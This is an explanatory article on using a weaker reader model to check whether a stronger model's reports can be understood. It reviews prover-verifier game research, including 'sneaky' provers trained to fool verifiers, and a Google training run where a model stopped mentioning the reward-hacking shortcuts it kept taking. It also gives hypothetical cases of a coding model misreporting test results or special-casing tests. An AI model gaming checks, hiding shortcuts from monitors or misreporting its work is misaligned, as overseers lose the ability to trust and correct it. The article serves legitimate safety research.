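# Using a second language model to check whether another model's output can be understood, and the problem of who checks the checker

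## What a reader model is asked to do, and why it was proposed

People now use large language models to carry out long jobs unsupervised and write reports on them. Anyone who has to act on such a report must first understand it. One proposed safeguard is to have a second language model read the report before the person does. This reader model has to show that it understood the text by restating it or answering questions about it. If its restatement or answers are wrong, the text goes back for rewriting.

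The generator is the model that writes the output. The reader model is a second model that reads the output to test whether a reader can understand it. A verifier is also a second model, but it judges whether the output is correct. "Checker" refers to either a reader model or a verifier. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a text, so it varies by reader. A database engineer may quickly understand a report that the shop owner paying for the database can't follow.

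### The steps of the check

1. The generator drafts a text, and someone (the generator itself, another model or a person) records what the text ought to convey.
2. The reader model receives the draft and nothing else.
3. It restates the main points in its own words, or answers questions about them.
4. A marker compares the restatement or the answers with the record.
5. The system releases the draft, sends it back for a rewrite, or withholds it.

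If the generator writes both the draft and the record, a pass shows only that the draft conveys what the generator intended. A person can write the record instead, but that takes much of the work the check was supposed to save. The marker is often another model, which also has to be trusted. This starts the regress of verification, the problem that trusting a checker seems to require another checker, without end.

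The reader model should be given only the draft, as the eventual reader will be. If it also has the earlier conversation or the program code, it can use them to fill gaps in the draft. It may also have memorised the answers. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), a study of how people process sentences, used a model to check whether stories still made sense after being altered. The researchers wrote new questions in case the model had memorised the published ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered all 60 questions correctly on the original stories, 55 on a version with disrupted coreference (the links between different expressions for the same person or thing), and 54 on a version with disrupted singletons (people or things that a text mentions only once). The researchers wanted the altered stories to stay readable, so these scores suited them. But the scores also show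 that a capable model can understand a text despite a fair amount of damage, so this kind of check can miss bad writing.

The questions can also be too easy. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-astra rewrote 20 paragraphs in two different ways, and four people each read one version of every paragraph. They correctly answered both comprehension questions about each paragraph, whichever version they read, so the questions could not have detected any difference in clarity. The readers also restated each paragraph's main claim, but nobody scored the restatements. This is a common trade-off, since free restatements reveal more than quizzes but take more work to mark.

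*Telegraph English* (2026) uses a tighter design to test a shorthand for shrinking the text that people feed to models. One model writes a factual question about a passage, rewords the right answer so that string matching can't find it, and adds three plausible wrong answers. The model under test then answers twice, once from the original passage and once from the shorthand. An error counts only if the model was right on the original and wrong on the shorthand, which separates problems with the text from the reader's own weakness. Newly written prose usually has no fuller original to compare with, though the model that wrote it could also supply a longer version.

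In one setup, the generator acts as a teacher and the reader model as a student. The teacher knows the subject and the student is tested on it using only what the lesson contained, so a failed exam counts against the lesson. The student is usually the smaller and weaker model, because a strong one can infer what the teacher left out. The teacher may revise the lesson and try again.

In the verifier version, the second model inspects the work and returns a verdict, without an exam. At the AI Engineer Summit in 2023, a conference for software developers, a speaker named Rajpal proposed checking a model's output against explicit constraints before an application uses it, an idea she credited to Alex Graveley. The online course lesson *check outputs* teaches developers to prompt a model to evaluate the quality of a response before users see it. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue*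 describes collections of smaller models that review questions and responses and block some of them, mainly for reasons such as legality and hate speech. Researchers have also used verifiers in training, rewarding a strong model for work that a small one can check.

A verifier may respond to a confusing draft with "unclear" or a score such as four out of ten, whereas a reader model gives a wrong answer. A person can compare that answer with the draft to find the phrase that caused it.

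### A worked example

Suppose that an online shop has been charging some customers twice, and its owner asks a coding model to fix the fault. An hour later the model files this report:

> Retries are now deduplicated by a hash of the order ID, so a timeout can no longer cause a customer to be charged twice. Refunds will keep using the old key until the next deploy. All the tests pass except the critical gateway test, which the sandbox can't reach.

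The system puts three questions to a reader model that has seen only these three sentences.

| Question | What the report ought to convey | The reader model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did some customers pay twice? | A payment request timed out and the software sent it again | The software repeated a payment request after a timeout |
| Does the fix cover refunds yet? | No, refunds change over at the next release | No, not until the next deployment |
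| Did the fix pass a test against the real payment service? | No, that test could not run | Yes, the tests show a green bar, including the gateway test |

The third answer is wrong, and it is easy to see why. "Bar" here means "except", but programmers also speak of a green bar when a whole set of tests passes. A hurried person could make the same mistake and switch on a payment fix that nobody had tried against the payment service. The system sends the failed question back, and the generator rewrites:

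> When a payment request timed out, the shop's software sent it again and sometimes charged the customer twice. The software now looks up the order number first and skips any order it has already charged. Refunds will still work the old way until the next release. The test against the real payment service has not run because the test machine cannot reach that service. All the other tests passed.

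A fresh copy of the reader model now answers all three questions correctly, and the report goes out. The copy has to be fresh because one with the first round in its context would already have the answers.

The reader model's two correct answers in the first round may also be misleading, because the model could interpret "retry dedup" and "gated on the order-ID hash", which the shop owner very likely could not. If the generator had repaired only the last sentence, the report would have passed, but the owner still would not have understood the first one. This is a false pass, a flawed output that the checker accepts. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, a good output that the checker rejects, as when a small model misinterprets a term that everyone on an engineering team uses daily.

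Discussions of such checks often conflate three questions: whether the reader can follow the text, whether the text is correct, and whether it truly describes what the generator did. The shop's report shows why they need separate answers. After the rewrite, the reader can follow it. But suppose that the shop's software gives every repeated request a new order number. The report is then incorrect, because the lookup finds nothing and the customer pays twice as before. A reader model could not detect this error from the prose alone, but a verifier with access to the code could. Now suppose that the generator ran only two of the other forty tests and wrote that all of them had passed. The sentence is still clear and the fix may still be sound. Only a record of the commands that the generator ran would expose the false claim.

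Legibility helps with the other two questions, because a person can dispute a claim only after understanding it. But it also makes a false claim easier to absorb. A pass from a reader model is therefore fairly good evidence that someone could check the report, but it gives little reason to believe what the report says.

### Why the idea has appeal now

In 2026 many people who work with language models complained that they could no longer understand what the models wrote. In May The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), a newsletter article, described Anthropic's new model as harder to follow on complex work. By August people were complaining about its successor, Claude Opus 5. The blog post *Pairing with AI #2* reproduces a code review comment in which Opus 5 called a minor acknowledgment message a garnish and wrote that "garnish shouldn't be able to take the meal down". The post also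 quotes the developer Matt Pocock: "I built this app and I have no idea what it's saying." The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) gathered a week of similar complaints from Reddit about Claude, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT. The round-up shows that the complaint had spread beyond one company's users, but it is weak evidence of how common the complaint was, because the site exists to document AI's faults. The style also got a nickname, "Claudish", which the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* explains as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", packed into very concise statements about complicated relationships.

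Anecdotes like these don't show whether the prose had really changed. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tried to measure the change in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two versions of Llama and three of Olmo, which let the researchers compare stages of training. Twelve of the models each held ten casual conversations with a simulated user. The nine larger models also each spent five sessions looking for bugs in real software projects, and all 14 wrote school essays, 980 in total.

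In this text the researchers counted features that earlier experiments had tied to slow or difficult reading.

| Feature | Example from the models' output or the paper | Why it costs a reader effort |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The word order is unusual and nothing marks where the clause begins |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
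| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out who does what |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must guess which nouns belong together |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | The reader holds "cat" in memory until "is" arrives |
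| Rare word sequence | "reader-patience budget" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |

The human baselines were film and television subtitles (for the chats), posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange (for the coding sessions) and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. All nine larger models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually describe living things. Most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses with the "that" left out. These baselines are rough. Film dialogue is a poor match for a chat with an assistant, and the human comparison for rare word sequences uses only the essays, because the subtitles and StackExchange posts had been used to define what counted as rare.

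Such a comparison could mislead if the models were discussing denser material than the people were. To check this, Clark and colleagues used a program to translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back. This roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes less common after translation, the model could have expressed the same content more plainly. In nearly all the frontier models' text, rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, lively verbs with inanimate subjects, and relative clauses without "that" became less common. Relative clauses with "that" became more common, so the models had been omitting an optional word. The changes were smaller in the essays, where grammatical dependencies stayed the same length or grew slightly, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

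The paper acknowledges that translation programs push all prose towards common phrasing, so any text would lose some of its unusual wording. But text from the small Llama and base Olmo models hardly changed on the measures of rare word sequences. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger for the version that follows instructions and larger still for the version that reasons at length, whose results resembled a frontier model's. The odd phrasing therefore seems to be associated with something in the later training.

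Clark and colleagues suspect that training gives current models little reason to write clearly. After learning from human text, the models go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and receive rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can grade the answer without a human reading it, so clarity isn't rewarded. Limits on how much text a model can hold at once also push it towards brevity. The researchers tested the effect of that push on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Almost every event had two correct phrasings, one of them shorter by a known number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers varied λ, which set how heavily training penalized length, and β, which set how strongly training held the model to its original habits.

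With β and the length penalty both at zero, repeated training runs ended anywhere between never and always choosing the short phrasing. With β still at zero and any length penalty, every run ended up choosing the short form more than 98% of the time in both trained constructions where "that" is optional. Human speakers vary with the context and tend to keep "that" when what follows is hard to predict. With β turned on, the model still shifted toward the short form, but more slowly. The preference for the short form also extended to other uses of "that" not seen in training. Of four unrelated constructions, it extended only to the possessive, and only with β at zero. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce clipped grammar in a very small model on an artificial task. It remains unknown whether a similar pressure produced the prose of Claude or GPT-5.6, because the researchers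 could not observe those models in training and had to rely on proxies.

The larger gap in the study is that Clark and colleagues counted features linked to reading difficulty but did not test whether people understood the text. A count of features may overstate the trouble, and the paper notes that object relative clauses are less difficult for readers when the wording is familiar. *Pairing with AI #2* gives another small reason for caution, because it concludes that Fable and Sonnet do not share Opus 5's problem, yet the Fable and Sonnet models in the study overuse several of the same features. Length is a further complication, since a dense rewrite could take longer to read per word and still take less time overall. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares human texts with shorter rewrites by language models and separates predicted reading time per word from predicted time for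 the whole text. Those predictions come from a model, so this study did not test human readers either.

The paper found that Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, improved on Opus 5, scoring lower on 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features across chat, coding and essays. In eight of them the 95% uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The Chinese news report *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026) relays figures from the model-comparison site Arena showing that the average sentence shrank from 12.14 words to 10.03, while the average answer grew from 453 words to 481. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had stopped compressing its writing so much. The marketing agency Graphite found that the new model's word choice was 19% closer to that of human writers, though 2,548 words, phrases and patterns still appeared at least twice as often as in human articles (reported in Franzen,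 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Anthropic said that communication had been a concern for users of Opus 5, and early testers praised the clearer writing in testimonials the company selected (reported in Oberoi, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*).

*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes from the improvement that developers can train for intelligibility directly. That may well be right, but the evidence is one pair of finished models, and comparing them doesn't show which change in training caused the improvement.

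Even if developers can fix the prose at the source, a reader model is useful, mostly because users cannot retrain Claude and the remedies within their reach do not test anything. *Pairing with AI #2* recommends standing instructions drawn from Simplified Technical English, a restricted language for aircraft maintenance manuals with 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 words. In its before-and-after example, the original begins "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds", which contains a relative clause of the kind that Clark and colleagues counted. The improved version untangles that clause but still says that a specification "keeps it honest", which gives an inanimate subject a verb that suits a living one. Such leftovers still have to be found, and a second model can find them cheaply. In September 2026 Clark and colleagues paid $11 per million input tokens for Claude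 Fable 5 and 22 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a small model can read a report for a fiftieth of the price of a large one.

### Who proposed it

The University of Waterloo page that Clark and colleagues cite has an interview with Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator from Claudish into plainer English. According to the page, the translator drew more than a million views on X. Deng points out that people who learn the style no longer need to keep asking for explanations. Both remedies help the reader after the model has produced the text, and neither is the reader-model check, in which a second model must show what it understood. Clark and colleagues call for methods that fit the output of models to human readers, but do not say which methods.

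The idea has no known single originator, and its parts developed separately. Developers had been putting checks between a model and its users since at least Rajpal's 2023 talk, and had started to consider what happens when an output fails. *Output guardrails*, a design document for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, discusses whether to tell users which check an answer failed or only that it failed one. KDnuggets' *Guardrails for LLMs* describes a readability check that forces a rewrite of responses that are too complex. It relies on formulas such as the automated readability index, which is based on word and sentence length and would give "calendar it" an excellent score. Meanwhile, researchers were using comprehension questions to test whether altered or compressed text kept its meaning. Among the 2026 complaints, The Closing Window came closest to combining these parts, with a set of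 tests meant to catch the same drift in future models.

Using a reader model introduces a problem that a readability formula does not have. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) works with BabelTele, a notation that deliberately gives up human readability while trying to keep the meaning understandable to a model. If a reader model can understand such text, it will pass reports that no person could use.

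## Training a strong model to be checked by a small one

Developers can use a checker to hold back bad reports, and they can also use its verdicts as rewards in training, so that the generator learns to write text that the checker accepts. This addresses unclear writing in the generator itself, but it makes the checker's mistakes more harmful, because the generator can learn to exploit them. Most research on the method uses verifiers, not reader models. When researchers know the right answer to a problem, a program can mark the verifier's verdict, whereas marking comprehension takes more work.

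### Why a weak checker can check a strong model

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose someone asks whether any selection from a list of 40 numbers adds up to exactly one million. A program that tries every selection may have to go through about a trillion of them, but anyone given a selection that works can confirm it with a pocket calculator. If no selection works, however, there is usually no similarly short way to prove it.

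Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems need, describe such cases as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover is powerful but untrusted, and the verifier is trustworthy but has limited computing power. A language model that writes out a solution plays the part of the prover, so "prover" here means a generator that argues for its answer. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, start from two standard definitions for yes-or-no questions:

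- A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it that the answer is yes when the answer really is yes.
- A verifier is sound if no prover can trick it into answering yes when the answer is no.

Completeness requires only one good prover, while soundness must hold for every possible prover, including ones that nobody has built yet. A useful verifier needs both, because it could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. In a check before release, gaps in completeness lead the verifier to reject good output, and gaps in soundness lead it to accept bad output.

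Anil and colleagues turned the exchange into a game for training two neural networks. The prover sends a message about a problem, and the verifier gives a probability *p* that the answer is yes. Training reduces each network's loss, a number that measures how badly it did. The verifier's loss is −log *p* if the true answer is yes and −log(1 − *p*) if it is no, so it falls as the verifier gives the true answer a higher probability. The prover's loss is −log *p* in both cases, so it falls as *p* rises. The two networks therefore have the same goal when the true answer is yes, but compete when it is no.

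The outcome depends on who commits first. A player commits by fixing how it will respond to every possible problem, which for a network means fixing its weights. The paper compares eight orderings of three events: the prover commits, the verifier commits, and the players see the problem. For each ordering, it examines the equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy.

| Ordering | Is a complete and sound verifier an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium give one? | What can go wrong |
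|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orderings) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Yes | No | The verifier may simply ignore the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then they see the problem | No | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Verifier sees the problem before it commits (four orderings) | No | No | The verifier fixes its answer to that one problem and learns no way of checking |

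When the prover commits first, the verifier can choose the best possible way to interpret its messages. Any difference between the messages for true and false claims would let the verifier reject the false ones, which would greatly increase the prover's loss, because −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. If half the claims are true, the verifier can't solve the problems alone, and the messages carry no information, then the verifier can do no better than *p* = 0.5, and the prover's loss stays at log 2, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, a failure the paper calls "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of putting out so much rubbish that nobody can tell what is true.

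If the verifier chooses its rule first, the prover adapts to whatever that rule accepts. Any loophole soon leads the verifier to accept false claims, which raises its loss, so the best rule is one that still works against the prover's best reply. A check before release follows the same order, since developers choose the checker first and keep it fixed while they retrain the generator or rewrite its prompts.

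Anil and colleagues tried the game on two small artificial tasks. In one, each image was a grid of 100 red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to determine the sign's colour. It could look at only part of the image, so the prover, which saw all of it, sent a message about where to look. A verifier can score well in training by exploiting a quirk of the prover, so the researchers froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier's precision, the share of its acceptances that were correct, was 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. When they attacked a verifier that had trained only with a fully cooperative prover, it accepted every false claim.

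The second verifier shows the risk of testing a checker only on honest work. The attacks on the first one are reassuring but incomplete, since a search can miss a false proof that the verifier would accept. The tasks were also far simpler than judging prose.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier's initial training (pretraining) used only about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

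The researchers first trained a prover for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones. Clark and colleagues suspect a similar lack of reward for clarity affected the models of 2026, although those models' prose became compressed rather than long-winded.

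Because the prover now had to solve a problem instead of arguing for "yes", the definitions changed. Let *x* be a problem, π(*x*) the prover's solution, and *v* the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The verifier can check the prover π if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, π(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same model family and every problem *x*, if π′(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

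The paper proves that these conditions correspond to equilibria of a game in which the verifier commits first. The proof assumes that a prover can represent any function from problems to solutions, which no real language model can do. Training also may not reach an equilibrium.

The experiment also relaxes both conditions. Completeness only has to hold with high probability, meaning that the prover is usually right and the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions. Soundness covers only provers of the same family, and in practice only the few kinds of attack the researchers trained. A good result therefore gives little assurance about text from another company's model, or from a person who tries to fool the verifier.

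Training went in rounds:

1. The starting prover wrote solutions to a set of problems, and the researchers balanced the correct and incorrect ones.
2. A fresh copy of the small model trained on these solutions until it tended to score correct ones above incorrect ones.
3. A fresh copy of the large model then trained against this verifier on different problems. Its prompt told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did so.
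4. In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones.
5. The researchers mixed solutions from both roles into the next verifier's training data and began again.

The tricks that had worked in one round became training examples for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover had to find others. One of OpenAI's examples shows how the prover's mistakes changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover gives Shawna's age correctly but then writes that five times nine is 36. In the third round, it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication is now right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

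Later verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three kinds of reward and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. After the first round, none of them found one within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attackers until the fourth round of retraining.

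A smaller verifier was not always better. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover produced nonsense. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father is full of phrases about "useful notations", states that Aliya is 3 dollars, and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote illegibly, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that the tiny verifier could not judge the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. Badly chosen training settings could also explain both failures. Still, the second result is a reason not to train a prover against a copy of itself.

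The choice of reward mattered too. One version rewarded the prover for a high verifier score only if the solution suited the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart, so the verifier could score well by learning the styles and ignoring the mathematics. The version that worked better penalized every solution with a below-average verifier score, even if it suited the role. This pushed the sneaky prover to imitate convincing work, and by the last round the classifier did little better than guessing.

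### What people could check, and what it cost

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of training, worked for at most four hours, and never learned which of their judgments were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

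The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as it went through more rounds of training. By the end, it solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were about as easy to judge. This is striking because the verifier had never learned from human judgments of clarity.

The trial was also narrow. The problems were easy and their solutions fairly standard, and the contractors only judged correctness, so nobody tested whether they could explain a solution or use it. The researchers also left out problems on which the model's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, which were about a third of the problems in each round. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the problems that were easiest or hardest for the model.

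The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This would support the same link, since mistakes that fooled the small model would also be fooling people. But the result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. According to an appendix, learning or fatigue may have affected the data. Practice should have made the contractors better at spotting mistakes, so the decline may be real, but fatigue could also have caused it.

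The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. According to OpenAI, it kept about half of the improvement from that training. The paper calls the lost accuracy a legibility tax, a term from a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, one of the researchers. Part of the tax may come from the experiment's design. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so the demand for simple explanations may also have restricted its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution to be readable.

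### Leaving the solver alone

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correct answers and then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which has about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion.

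The translator also has two roles. As the faithful translator, it earns rewards for a convincing solution that ends with the solver's answer. As the sneaky translator, it receives the correct answer and earns rewards for a convincing solution that ends with an incorrect one. The verifier learns to distinguish solutions with correct answers from those with incorrect ones.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required a complete system to solve every problem correctly. Under the new definition, the verifier must accept the translation whenever its answer is correct, but the solver can make mistakes. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every solution with a wrong answer. Kim and Lee prove that, if the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the verifier meets both conditions and the translator always keeps the solver's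 answer.

When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator therefore has to argue for a false answer. At equilibrium, the verifier rejects the result, which would give a user reason to distrust the solver. In the experiment, however, every translation of a wrong answer earned a negative reward, and the penalty was smallest for one that kept the answer and scored just above its group's average.

The researchers measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

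| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 before this training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably makes the method look better than it is. Kim and Lee put the tax in the OpenAI experiment at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy instead of 80%), while accuracy fell by almost 35 points in their own version of that game. They acknowledge that their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss.

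The evidence that the translations are easier to check is much weaker. In the second of two training rounds, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false solutions, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. The faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured. When the researchers used an even smaller verifier in a preliminary experiment, they saw little improvement in legibility. They ran no human trial, so it is unknown whether people would find the translations easier to check.

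"Faithful" also has a very limited meaning here. A translation counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it reaches that answer by a different route. That may be enough for a mathematics problem, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, but the reader of a report on completed work needs to know what the model did. If a coding model's notes show that it wrote code to recognize the test cases, a translator could leave this out, describe a proper fix instead, and still score as perfectly faithful.

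### When the verdict becomes a reward

An accident at Google shows how training can remove such admissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

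During the run, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total grew in line with the suspicious features, the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 of 100 to about 46 of 126.

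A shortcut still earned the reward for a successful solution, and the penalty depended on what the model wrote about it. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut and losing some reward, or by no longer mentioning the shortcut and keeping the full reward. Google also examined a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the run was small.

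In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues from earlier research of this kind that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because this teaches the model to defeat the signal. In a milder example from the OpenAI experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained some provers only to raise the verifier's score, without checking their answers. In the early rounds, these provers learned to write convincing but wrong solutions, and the researchers continued each run until accuracy fell below 20%. Training on human approval carries a similar risk.

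Training with a reader model can avoid Google's mistake, because a comprehension test need not penalize bad news. In the shop example, the report should convey that the test against the real payment service did not run. Rewarding the generator when the reader model correctly identifies whether that test ran encourages it to report the gap clearly, whereas rewarding it when the reader model judges the fix safe encourages it to obscure the gap. The same small model could make either judgment, so the choice of question matters more than the choice of model.

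The record of what the text should convey must also come from a source other than the generator. Otherwise a false claim like the one about the shop's forty tests would match the record, and training would reward it. A log of the generator's commands would prevent that match, but it would not help with a fact that no question covers. Under enough training pressure, a generator may learn to omit facts that the questions tend not to cover. Scoring a text by how well a weaker model performs a task with it broadens the test, but an omission still lowers the score only if it affects the task.

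It also matters which text the reward applies to. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model to make its reasoning readable could make it better at hiding its intentions, and they prefer a separate model that turns the reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee's design follows that advice and leaves the solver's reasoning unchanged, so investigators can still compare it with the translation. Google's silent share is a useful example for that comparison, because its analysts could look for signs of shortcuts in the solutions and then check how often the reasoning mentioned them. A developer could likewise count the failures that appear in the solver's reasoning but not in the translation. That count should not be part of the reward, because the translator may learn to satisfy it too.

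Even with these precautions, the generator may learn to write in ways that suit only one reader model. Retraining the reader on texts that fooled it, as the prover-verifier games do with verifiers, should help. But the games identify those texts by using known answers, which don't exist for most reports on real work. Developers would need to test the generator's writing on other reader models that were never used to compute the reward, and preferably on some people, to find out whether a higher comprehension score means clearer writing.

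The same reader model has an easier task when it is used only to filter drafts, not to train the generator. It only has to catch the confusing drafts that the generator already tends to write. Its mistakes let bad drafts through but don't teach the generator to produce more of them. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, with only a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking in a stronger model's reasoning. That kind of check depends on the stronger model continuing to write down its intentions.

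However, a filter can quickly come to act like a reward. Suppose a reader model wrongly passes one flawed draft in twenty, and the system requests a new draft after every rejection. If the generator keeps producing flawed drafts and the reader's mistakes are independent, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even without training the generator, the system has searched its output for drafts the reader accepts. If the developer then trains the next version on those drafts, the filter becomes a training signal.

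## Testing a text by what a weaker model can do with it

The simplest way to use a reader model is to ask it whether a draft is clear, but nobody can check whether its answer is right. The reader model that misread the shop's report might well have called it clear, because a reader who finds one sensible meaning has little reason to look for another. The question about the payment test revealed the misreading because it had a right answer.

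Ratings can also depend on the wrong feature of a text. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied explanations that accompany a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations on a five-point scale, and separately measured how much each explanation helped a reader model predict the answer. The ratings had little to do with how much an explanation helped, and were most closely related to whether it gave the answer away. These raters were people, and models that rate legibility may go wrong in other ways.

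In a comprehension test, a correct result is evidence that the text can be understood only if the reader model couldn't have produced it from what it already knew, or by copying an answer that the text or the question gave away. Much of the work in designing these tests is ruling out those two possibilities.

### Answering questions from the text alone

Researchers had mostly scored summaries by their similarity to one written by a person before they developed tests based on question answering. *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2017) proposed treating a passage as a small knowledge base and using it to answer many questions. Comparing the answers from two passages shows which facts one of them lacks. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) turned the idea into a metric called QAEval. One model writes questions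 and answers from a human reference summary, and another tries to answer the questions from the summary being tested. The score is the share of questions the second model answers correctly, so 14 correct answers out of 20 give the summary a score of 70%.

When researchers used QAEval to compare whole summarization systems, it agreed with human judgments better than other automatic metrics did. That comparison averages over dozens of summaries, which evens out mistakes on single questions. But a check before release covers only one report, often with only a few questions.

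Even in the shop example, a model that has learned about online payments could use prior knowledge to guess, without seeing the report, that customers paid twice because the software repeated a request. It could also guess from the word "yet" in "Does the fix cover refunds yet?" that the answer is no. To control for this, the tester can put the same questions to a copy of the reader model that has not seen the report, and credit the report only for the answers that improve. Telling a capable model to act like a beginner does not replace this control, as the title of *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests. That paper also has a useful mix of questions. Its 750 questions on 156 texts require readers to locate information, draw inferences across a text, or reflect on it critically. Most of the shop questions are about information that the report states outright, and such questions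 are the easiest to answer by matching words.

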